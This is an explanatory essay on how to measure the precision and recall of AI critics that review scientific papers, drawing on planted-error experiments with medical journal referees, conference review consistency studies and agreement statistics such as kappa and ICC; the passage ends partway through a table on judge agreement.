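# Precision and recall in critique: what studies of scientific peer review teach about AI critics

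## What to count: caught flaws, missed flaws, false complaints and trivial ones

Most scholarly papers go through peer review before publication. A journal's editor or a conference's programme committee sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, called referees. Each referee writes a report that lists the paper's problems and usually recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor or committee then decides, and at a journal the authors often have to answer the reports point by point. The number of criticisms in a report varies widely. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the referee reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms and counted between 1 and 72 per report, with a median of 7.

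An AI critic is a program that uses a large language model to do the report-writing part of this job. It takes in a paper and returns a list of problems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested several critics that consisted of just one model and a one-sentence request for a referee report. Their own system, Skepthical, also recomputes numbers with code, checks equations with algebra software and fetches the cited papers to see whether they support the claims. Kim and colleagues mention that AAAI, a large AI conference, ran an AI critic on all 22,977 main-track submissions for 2026. Programmers use similar tools to review code.

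Referees and AI critics can both miss a real flaw in a paper, or complain about something that is not wrong or does not matter. Researchers who study peer review have been measuring these failures for decades. Much of what they learned applies to AI critics, but only if the tester is strict about what counts as one complaint and what counts as a good one.

### What counts as a complaint

A complaint is one criticism of one aspect of the work. A critique, such as a referee report or a code review, is a set of complaints. If two referees both object to Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because the colours are hard to read, they have made two different complaints about the same target. Kim and colleagues mostly separated complaints by following the referees' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. This choice matters because a critic that spreads one mistaken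 point over three bullets is counted as making three bad complaints instead of one.

Someone then has to judge each complaint. Kim and colleagues gave this task to 45 scientists, who first decided whether a complaint was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if they found it at least somewhat significant, they decided whether the critic had given enough evidence for it.

A complaint is valid if the work really has the problem it describes, and false if it doesn't. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the critics in that experiment, wrongly objected that a paper on future air quality in China did not correct for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper includes a calibration procedure to correct it, with its own equation, and the expert could cite the line numbers.

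A trivial complaint is correct but too minor to be worth the reader's time. Typos are the easy case. In a harder case, GPT-5.2 pointed out that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal. The complaint asks for something the field does not expect, so for the paper's authors it counts as trivial. Where to draw the line between trivial and useful complaints is partly a matter of choice. The scientists' rating scale had a middle grade for typos and matters of style, and a lower one for points that a referee would do better to delete.

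### Ten flaws and eight complaints

Suppose a paper has 10 important flaws and a critic makes 8 complaints about it. Four are valid and important, each identifying a different one of the 10 flaws. Two are valid but trivial (a mislabelled axis and a missing comma in a reference), so they are not among the 10. The last two are false.

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critique catches. Precision is the share of its complaints that are valid. A stricter version of precision also counts trivial complaints as failures.

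| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4 of 10 flaws caught | 40% |
| Precision | 6 of 8 complaints valid | 75% |
| Precision, trivial complaints counted as failures | 4 of 8 complaints valid and important | 50% |

Recall is based on the number of flaws caught rather than the number of complaints, so if two of the four important complaints had been about the same flaw, recall would have dropped to 30% and precision would have stayed the same. Recall also depends on which flaws are listed. If the compiler had included the mislabelled axis and the missing comma among the ten flaws, the same critique would have caught six of them, and its recall would have been 60%.

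The two versions of precision can differ widely. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. They examined 316 of its complaints by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. But they rated only 86 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. Counting only those, precision falls to 27%, even though each paper was chosen because the checker had flagged something potentially substantive in it. An author who wants a clean final draft might care about the first figure, while an editor with a decision to make would probably care about the second.

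### Why a critique has no false-alarm rate

Doctors usually want to know a medical test's false-alarm rate, the share of healthy people whom it wrongly marks as ill. Calculating it requires the number of true negatives, the healthy people whom the test correctly cleared. For a critique, the true negatives would be all the sound things in the paper that the critic left alone, and there is no natural way to count them. The critic in the example made two false complaints. If the paper has 200 sound sentences, the false-alarm rate is 1%, but if one counts every sound number, symbol, citation and inference separately and gets 2,000, the rate for the same critique is 0.1%.

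Radiologists met this problem long ago, because they report what looks abnormal on a scan and don't list everything that looks fine. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) uses two radiologists' readings of full-body scans of 84 children. Between them, the radiologists reported 249 distinct lesions, 173 of which both had found. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and calculating it requires the number of places that both considered normal. For the same readings, kappa was −0.129, worse than chance, when that number was set to zero, 0.789 when each child was assumed to have 17 possible lesion sites, and 0.815 with 95 sites.

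Chakraborty's *Empirical plots*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of data, explains the asymmetry. If the true lesions are known, an observer can identify the ones a radiologist left unmarked, but a healthy spot that the radiologist considered and rightly passed over leaves no trace. Chakraborty also warns against estimating the number of such spots by dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion, since lesions are not equally likely everywhere and readers do not look equally hard everywhere. Using the number of sentences in a paper to estimate how many passages a critic rightly passed over has the same defect.

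There are two ways to get countable negatives, and both involve a trade-off. The first is to ask for one verdict per paper, such as whether it contains a serious error. The false-alarm rate is then the share of sound papers that the critic judges unsound. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a 2026 survey, describes a test of this sort by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 931 altered versions of 133 papers. In 391 of them, the edit broke the scientific support for a claim. In the other 540, which are the countable negatives, the edit did not affect soundness.

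But a single verdict leaves out detail. The two radiologists agreed on whether a child had any lesion in 81 of 84 cases, though they disagreed about 76 of the 249 lesions. Worse, a critic that condemns a flawed paper because of a false complaint, and misses the actual flaw, is still scored as having reached the right verdict.

The second way is to use a fixed checklist, with items such as whether the paper reports its sample size and whether the percentages in each table add up. Every item gets a yes or a no, so the tester can count the items that the critic correctly passed. Carpentier and colleagues describe the radiological version, which divides the body into regions, each of which gets a rating. But a checklist covers only what its maker thought of, and a good referee is valuable partly for raising objections that nobody anticipated.

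For open-ended critique, that leaves precision, which needs no true negatives. Calculating it requires only the critic's complaints and a judgement of each. It also reflects the reader's experience of how often a complaint is worth something.

One weakness of precision is that it depends on how many flaws the paper has. A critic that catches 40% of the flaws in any paper and always adds two false complaints would make four valid complaints out of six on a paper with ten flaws, a precision of 67%. On a paper with five flaws its precision would be 50%, and on a flawless paper it would be zero. Precision measured on weak manuscripts is therefore a poor guide to how the critic will do on strong ones.

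The names of measures in the literature can also mislead. Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" for each critic, meaning the share of its flags on unaltered papers that turned out to be false. This is roughly one minus precision, so it can't be compared directly with the false-alarm rate of a medical test.

### Why recall is harder to get than precision

To measure precision, a tester needs someone competent to judge each complaint. This can be slow, and experts will disagree, but a review with eight complaints needs only eight judgements. Measuring recall requires a full list of the paper's real flaws, including those no one has noticed, which nobody has for a real paper.

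Published papers can't be assumed free of mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues ran the GPT-5 checker on 2,500 of them, and it flagged at least one mistake in 2,481. Even allowing for false complaints, very few of those papers can have had none, and the checker surely missed some mistakes. The researchers therefore measured precision and recall in separate experiments. For precision, they judged whether flags raised on real papers were correct. For recall, they took five papers by members of their own team, made three copies of each, put six mistakes into every copy and ran the checker on each copy three times. On average it caught 60.0% of the 90 inserted mistakes, not counting any that were already in the papers.

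Researchers usually plant errors in this way because they have no complete list of a paper's real flaws. This measures recall but can leave precision unknown. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best critic, GPT-5.5 in a June 2026 test, caught 71 of them and produced 512 findings in total. Nobody judged the findings that matched no planted error, so the critic's precision is unknown.

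The other substitute is a list of flaws taken from human referees. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which recall is the share of the referees' good complaints that the AI critic also raises. This is useful, but it measures resemblance to the referees as much as the ability to find flaws, because a critic gets no credit for a real flaw that all the referees overlooked. In their experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, about 26% of the AI complaints matched nothing a referee had written, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

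The borrowed list does more damage if a tester also uses it to measure precision. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7's comments on 20 computer architecture submissions with those of human reviewers, and between 4 and 54 AI comments per paper had no human match. A match is decent evidence that a complaint is valid, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is false, so the tester can only find out by judging the complaint itself.

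### Saying more or saying less

A critic can usually raise one of the two measures at the expense of the other without getting any better at finding flaws. Suppose the critic in the example has a private order of confidence, and its user can tell it where to stop. With invented numbers for a shorter and a longer critique of the same ten-flaw paper:

| Complaints made | Important | Trivial | False | Recall | Precision | Strict precision |
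|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 70% | 60% | 35% |

All three rows describe the same critic at different operating points, where an operating point is the mix of recall and precision at which the critic is set to work. Search engines also have a range of operating points, and Stanford University's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* shows the standard way to display them, which is to cut the ranked list after the first result, the second, the third and so on, calculate precision and recall for each cut, and plot the pairs as a curve. At the extremes, a critic that objects to everything catches every flaw but is useless, while one that makes a single safe complaint has perfect precision but misses nine flaws out of ten.

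Recall alone can be misleading. In Litvak's results, the critics that caught more planted errors generally reported more findings. For example, the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 errors with 125 findings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 with 356. Some of that difference may come from skill and some from volume, and recall cannot separate the two. Volume doesn't explain all the differences, since GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort caught 71 errors with 512 findings, while the same model without reasoning caught 66 with 704.

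Critics also differ in how much recall they gain, and how much precision they lose, by making more complaints. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their benchmark with a limit of five complaints per paper and again with a limit of fifteen. An AI judge rated each complaint, and only correct, significant and well-supported ones counted towards precision. GPT-5.4's average output rose from 3.6 complaints to 7.4 and its recall from 27% to 42%, while its precision did not fall (94% and 95%), so at the lower limit it had left out good complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 was tested in two separate reviewing systems. In one it made 4.7 complaints per paper, with a recall of 39% and a precision of 71%. In the other it made 18.6, about four times as many for the user to read, with a recall of 41% and a precision of 58%.

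## What referees catch when errors are planted

Most of what is known about human recall comes from medical journals, whose editors had both a reason to test their referees and a database of several hundred of them. The usual method was to write errors into a paper, send it out for review, and count how many the referees mentioned.

### Three experiments at medical journals

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a real paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet printed. With its authors' permission, they added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees on the journal's list. The 221 who sent in a report commented on a median of two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. The trial was published in *JAMA* in 1998, and an abstract is in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*,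 retold the experiment as a dialogue between an editor and Socrates. The editor says the errors were ones of method, analysis and interpretation, that quite a lot of referees found none, and that a few wrote angry letters when they learned of the trick.

Godlee and her colleagues ran the trial mainly to test whether referees do better when they can't see who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports, and found no significant difference either way. One group of referees got the paper in the journal's usual manner and didn't know they were in a study. Another group worked under the same conditions but did know, and the two performed about equally well. With some 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that referees behave very differently when they know they are being tested.

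For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent the referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious paper containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. It described a trial in which the drug propranolol supposedly relieved migraine. Of the journal's 262 referees, 203 returned a review. They missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

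The largest experiment was again at the *BMJ*. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited about 600 referees and sent them three papers over the course of the study. Each paper was a published randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance. All three dealt with ways of organising clinical work, so that no medical speciality had an advantage. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors in each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the detailed error counts.

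| Experiment | Major errors planted | Found by the typical referee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, *BMJ* | 8 (not split into major and minor) | 2 (median) | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 10 | about a third | about 33% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 (mean) | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 (mean) | 30% |
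| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 (mean) | 33% |

The five shares are very close together, but they don't establish a constant rate for human referees, because whoever plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. More blatant errors would have raised all five. The table supports only the narrower claim that when editors and methodologists choose flaws they consider serious, one referee's report usually leaves out two thirds or more of them.

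Sloppy scoring doesn't explain the low counts. In the 2004 trial, two researchers independently counted the major errors each report identified, without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample probably wasn't unusually weak either. Just under half of the referees approached agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors on it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for the second and third papers come from referees who had, on average, done better on the first.

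Referees also differ widely in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishers and the failings of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first *BMJ* paper as 1.9 errors, which is large next to a mean of 2.58. It was not unusual for a referee to find none of the nine errors, or to find four or five. If an editor sends a paper to only one referee, the number of errors caught therefore depends heavily on who that referee is.

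### Which errors referees noticed

Referees caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three *BMJ* papers. A trial's argument depends on chance deciding who gets which treatment, because otherwise the groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the treatment. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other referees.

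Schroter and colleagues warn editors that referees are particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. A plausible reason is that referees need knowledge from outside the paper to spot these errors, whereas randomisation is a standard topic in any course on judging trials, and a flaw in it appears in one passage of the methods section.

Referees missed both major and minor errors, and the results don't support the idea that they miss the major ones because they spend their time on the minor ones. In Baxt's experiment, referees found a smaller share of the minor errors than of the major ones, whatever they recommended. In the 2004 *BMJ* trial, adding the minor errors to the total didn't change the results.

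### What training changed, and for how long

The *BMJ* trial tested whether training helps referees. After the first paper, the researchers gave one group no training, gave another a full-day workshop, and posted a self-teaching package to a third. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The referees received a second paper two to three months later and a third about six months after that.

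On the second paper, the untrained referees found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and those with the self-teaching package found 3.14. The gain of roughly one error is real but small, and even the best group missed nearly six. The gain did not require more time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, reports an average of 117 minutes per review with training and 109 without, a difference too small to count as an effect.

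By the third paper, the trained referees' advantage was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each referee did at the start. The gap shrank mainly because the untrained referees found more errors, with their average rising from 2.13 to 2.71. The trained groups averaged 3.37 and 3.18 on the third paper, slightly more than before, so they don't seem to have forgotten what they learned. Perhaps the untrained referees learned from practice, or perhaps the third paper's errors suited them, and the trial can't show which. Some of the training's advantage may also have remained, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

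Training affected referees' recommendations for longer than it affected the errors they listed. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught referees recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained ones. On the third paper, the figures were 91% and 74%.

Two editors in the trial also scored the overall quality of each review from 1 to 5, using a validated questionnaire. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Around four in five referees in each training group had expected their reviews to improve.

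Other trials give little reason to expect much more from short courses. The 2016 meta-analysis pooled four of them, with 616 referees, and found no effect of training on report quality, although the trials' results were inconsistent and the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Emails reminding referees to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely authors report their work.

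### The same methods with a different result

A referee's recall also depends on whether the study had a positive result, which ought to be irrelevant. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested this with 210 referees at two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of a report on a randomised trial, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and the treatments did not differ in the other. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), referees were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version, found more errors in the version with no difference, and scored the positive version's methods higher.

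Both versions contained the same errors. Emerson and colleagues report that referees found an average of 0.85 of them in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, so a welcome result roughly halved their recall. The most likely explanation is that people read a disappointing paper with more suspicion. Some referees may also have decided first that they didn't want the paper and then looked for reasons, which would produce the same numbers.

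Recall depends on the paper's result as well as on the referee and the error. A tester who plants errors only in papers with exciting results could get a much lower figure than one who plants the same errors in papers with null results. Testers can easily control for this by making a version of the paper with each kind of result, as Emerson's group did, but the *BMJ* experiments did not vary the direction of the result.

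### One error in a central claim

The researchers who planted errors in the medical papers said they had included so many that the papers were far worse than anything a good journal would normally send out for review. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried a different design at a leading machine-learning conference between 2022 and 2024. He describes the experiment in slides included in *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025). Shah's team wrote one paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so referees could not miss them by skipping an appendix. The conference's programme chairs helped put the variants through the normal review process, where they received 79 reviews.

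Counts from the experiment appear in Makkuni (2025), *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's account of a talk by Shah. In 54 cases the referee made no comment on the erroneous part, in 19 the referee considered it sound, and in one the referee wrote that it looked fishy. Makkuni attaches these counts to the variant with the most blatant error, but they almost certainly cover the whole experiment, because Shah's slides give 79 as the total for all three variants. The counts add up to 74, which leaves five reviews unexplained. Even if all five had questioned the error, fewer than one in ten referees would have done so.

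That is far worse than the quarter to a third caught in the medical experiments, but it's one paper in one field, and Shah lists generalisability as an important limitation. An error in a machine-learning argument may take an hour of careful work to verify, whereas anyone who knows what to look for can see a flawed randomisation procedure.

The 19 reviews that called the part sound are perhaps the most worrying, because they look like evidence that somebody checked the key contribution. If a review doesn't mention it, an editor can treat it as unchecked.

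### Did referees simply stop early?

One obvious objection to these low counts is that a referee who finds one fatal flaw has no reason to look for seven more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this point from experience in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had been a referee in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, evidently Godlee's. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered a fuller list, which they never requested. She suspected that many referees had likewise decided to "hole the paper below the waterline" and get back to their jobs.

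If her three flaws were among the eight, she did better than the median referee, but the experiment would still have recorded her as missing five. Schroter and colleagues concede that some referees in their own trial may also have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper.

We can use referees' recommendations to test whether early stopping is the main reason for low counts. If it is, referees who recommended rejection should list the fewest errors. Those who asked for a revision should list more, because the authors would need to know everything that had to be fixed.

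Referees who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if referees stopped looking once they had reason to reject a paper. In Baxt's experiment, the 117 referees who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted a revision found 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17%. The last two groups together found about 27%. The *BMJ* data show the same pattern.

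Finding many flaws leads referees to reject a paper, but Emerson's results suggest that wanting to reject it may also lead them to find more flaws. This hardly matters for the objection, since a decision to reject cannot explain why referees who recommended acceptance or revision left out the remaining errors.

Shah's experiment is even harder to explain by referees stopping early, because each variant had only one planted error. A referee might still have found an unplanted flaw and stopped there, but that can't account for the 19 who declared the erroneous part sound.

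Early stopping probably lowers the counts of the referees who recommended rejection, so those counts are best read as minimums. It doesn't explain why the other referees found so few errors. Its importance also depends on who is reading the report. An editor may need only one good reason to reject a paper, but an author who wants to repair it can't use a flaw that the referee saw and didn't mention.

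Greenhalgh complained more broadly that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as finding errors, when it is really a matter of interpretation and judgement. She has a point. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for papers as poor as their test papers. Although referees typically found fewer than three of nine major errors, 70% of those who stayed in the study recommended rejecting the first paper, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

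Between 30% and 42% of the referees would have let a very bad paper through to revision or acceptance. The rejection rate for bad papers is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same referees reject good ones. The *BMJ* can print only a small proportion of what it receives, so a referee who recommends rejection out of habit will usually agree with the editors. Such a referee would also have been right about all three test papers, since none of them was sound.

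The simplest remedy in a new test is to ask referees explicitly for every serious problem, or to plant only one error in each copy. Planting one error per copy requires more copies and more referees, but then nobody has to guess why a report is short.

### A study that counted false alarms as well

Few studies of human reviewers measure both what they catch and what they wrongly flag. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, did so with a fixed checklist. They used flaws already present in 119 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to 24 medical journals, rather than planting errors.

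Eight of the checklist's nine items came from CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, and covered matters such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harms occurred. The ninth was whether the researchers had changed the trial's primary outcome, the main thing it set out to measure, after registering the study. Two experienced reviewers of medical evidence assessed every manuscript, and their agreed judgement served as the correct answer. They were told to call an item incomplete only if the gap would really obstruct someone trying to use the trial in a systematic review.

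Chauvin's team then compared two ways of finding the gaps. In the first, an early-career researcher who had never refereed a trial took an online course and checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that lists what authors should report for each item. The second was the journals' usual peer review. The team combined the reports from all of a manuscript's referees, 2.5 on average, and counted an item as flagged if any of them had raised it.

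Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of adequate items that the reviewer leaves unflagged.

| | Early-career researcher with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Changed primary outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Changed primary outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

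Over all nine items and 119 manuscripts, the novices with the tool made 352 correct flags and 241 false ones, while the usual referees made 80 correct and 131 false ones. The tool thus added 272 correct flags and 110 false ones. Per manuscript, authors would have received about three justified requests and two unjustified ones, instead of fewer than one justified and about one unjustified.

Precision, calculated from the same counts, was 59% for the novice researchers with COBPeer and 38% for the usual referees. The usual referees had higher specificity only because they flagged so little. Since 39% of all the items were inadequate, the items they flagged were no more likely to be inadequate than items picked at random. On average, they classified 5.03 of the nine items per manuscript correctly, fewer than the 5.46 they would have got right by calling every item adequate. The novices classified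 6.39 correctly.

This doesn't show that the journals' referees were useless. They had a whole paper to judge and hadn't been asked to check these nine items, while the early-career researchers had a single task and knew they were in a study. Some of the "false" flags may also be accurate but trivial complaints. A referee who asks for more detail about blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment) may be right that the detail is missing, even if a systematic reviewer could manage without it. When Chauvin's team had the experts recheck all 372 false flags, the experts changed their minds about only eight. But they were applying the same standard as before, so this shows only that they were consistent, and other experts could choose a different standard.

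The averages over the nine items also hide large differences between them. For trial registration, the researchers using COBPeer caught 89% of the inadequate reports and correctly passed 95% of the adequate ones. For harms, they flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts, so they caught 97% of the inadequate reports but passed only 8% of the adequate ones. A study that measured only detection would have ranked harms as the tool's best item, though a flag there gave an editor almost no information.

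### The complaints that nobody judged

Godlee, Baxt and Schroter counted how many of the planted errors each report identified, but nobody checked whether the referees' other comments were true, so the precision of these referees is unknown. The quality questionnaire in the 2004 *BMJ* trial had items on whether referees substantiated their comments, but a well-argued comment can still be wrong.

Trained referees named about one more planted error on the second paper, and were more inclined to recommend rejection on both later papers. They may have become better at telling sound work from unsound, or just harder to please. Because all the papers deserved rejection, harsher referees would also look like better ones. To tell the difference, Schroter and colleagues would have had to send some of their referees the same paper without the planted errors and count how many found fault with it anyway.

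## What agreement between referees does and does not show

Godlee, Baxt and Schroter could count what referees missed because they had planted the errors themselves. Most research on referees has no list of known errors, so it measures inter-rater reliability, or how much two referees of the same paper agree, which is easier to observe. Two referees can write completely different reports and both be right about everything, so low agreement between their individual complaints doesn't show that either is wrong, though critics of peer review often treat low agreement as proof of error. Disagreement about verdicts is some evidence of error, because when one committee accepts a paper and another rejects it, they can't both be right unless the paper was borderline.

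### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave about 10% of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Each had its own referees and its own area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the referees and recommend a decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

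| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Researchers were alarmed that the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers that the first had accepted. Both figures come from the same table, but the second sounds much worse because the committees rejected most papers, so most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected.

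The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same result. The committees disagreed about 203 papers (23.0%), and when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Rejections were more stable, with only 14.9% of rejected papers accepted by the other committee. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the reviews, and the 23.0% counts these as agreements. Excluding them raises the figure to 26.6%.

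*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the same quantity for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, by simulating second committees from the public review scores. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 are between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. They are probably a little low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the experimental figure was 26.6%.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and her colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers and asked why the decisions had differed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the multiple-choice responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found an important problem that the other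 had not, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The conference ultimately rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the chairs considered them fatally flawed.

Only the third group is clearly about recall, and none of the three requires anyone to have made a false complaint.

### Correcting for chance

The two committees of 2014 agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%. A program that rejected every paper would also have agreed with the first committee on 123. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure when one verdict is much more common than the other.

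Cohen's kappa, the measure that gave such different results for the children's scans, tries to correct for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but picked papers at random. The 2014 committees accepted 25.9% and 26.5% of the papers. By chance, they would both have accepted 6.9% and both rejected 54.5%, so *p*ₑ is about 0.61. Kappa is then (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33, so the committees' agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect. The program that rejects everything has a kappa of zero. For 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues report a 35% improvement over chance, which is in effect a kappa of 0.35.

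The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a similar measure for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than differences between referees scoring the same paper. The ICC would be 1 if referees of the same paper always gave it the same score and scores differed between papers. It would be about zero if two scores for one paper were no more alike than scores for two different papers.

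*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. The ICC means that only about a third of the variation in referees' scores reflected a shared view of the manuscripts. Bornmann and colleagues interpret the kappa as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict, but the formula implies a smaller gain. If chance alone produced 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.17 would mean 67% agreement.

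The true averages may be lower still, because larger studies found less agreement. In the meta-analysis, the expected ICC falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. The likely reason is publication bias, meaning that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. Averaging in a way that gives large studies much more weight yields a mean ICC of 0.23. Bornmann's team found that neither scientific discipline nor hiding the authors' names from referees significantly affected agreement.

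Agreement is also informative only if the referees worked independently. Huang points out that ICLR's public scores are from after the referees had read one another's reviews, so some of the apparent consensus comes from referees adjusting to their colleagues. Discussion may bring a committee's members closer together, but at NeurIPS 2021 it barely increased agreement between the two committees, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards.

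### Two referees who are never wrong

All these figures concern verdicts and scores. Agreement on complaints works differently, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a paper has 100 flaws, and each of two referees independently catches 30% of them and makes no false complaints. On average they will have 9 flaws in common, since 30% of 30% is 9%. Together they will find 51 different flaws (30 + 30 − 9), so the shared ones make up about 18% of the total. Every complaint in both reports would be valid, though an author who compared them might take the small overlap as a sign that the referees disagreed.

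In general, if both referees have a recall of *r*, the flaws they both find make up *r* / (2 − *r*) of all the flaws found by either. Half would be shared only if each referee had a recall of 67%, roughly twice what referees achieved in the medical experiments.

Real referees are not fully independent. Some flaws are easier to see than others, which increases the overlap, and editors often choose referees with different specialities, which reduces it. In each row of this table, both referees catch 30 of the 100 flaws on average and make no false complaints:

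| How the referees find flaws | Found by both | Found by at least one | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with all flaws equally easy | 9 | 51 | 18% |
| Independently, with a 50% chance for half the flaws and 10% for the rest | 13 | 47 | 28% |
| One finds only statistical flaws, the other only clinical ones | 0 | 60 | 0% |

Low overlap is therefore compatible with perfect precision. High overlap doesn't guarantee good precision, because two referees who share a misconception will make the same false complaint. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but worthless.

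In the reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues found that 25.8% of one referee's complaints matched another referee's, meaning that both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. The figure was 43.8% when the complaints only had to concern the same part. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and the researchers corrected the results for its measured error rate.

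Two independent referees who are never wrong would produce that 25.8% if each had a recall of about 26%, close to what the medical experiments found. Two independent referees who each catch 52% of the flaws but are wrong in half of their complaints would produce about the same figure, as long as they never make the same false complaint. Under these assumptions, the overlap gives only recall multiplied by precision, so someone has to judge which complaints are correct to separate the two.

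### When nearly every answer is the same

The judges may disagree with one another too. Kim's team therefore had a second expert judge the complaints about 27 of the 82 papers. Only complaints that passed one question went on to the next, so the number of complaints falls with each question.

| Question | Complaints rated by both experts | Same answer | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this human complaint correct? | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
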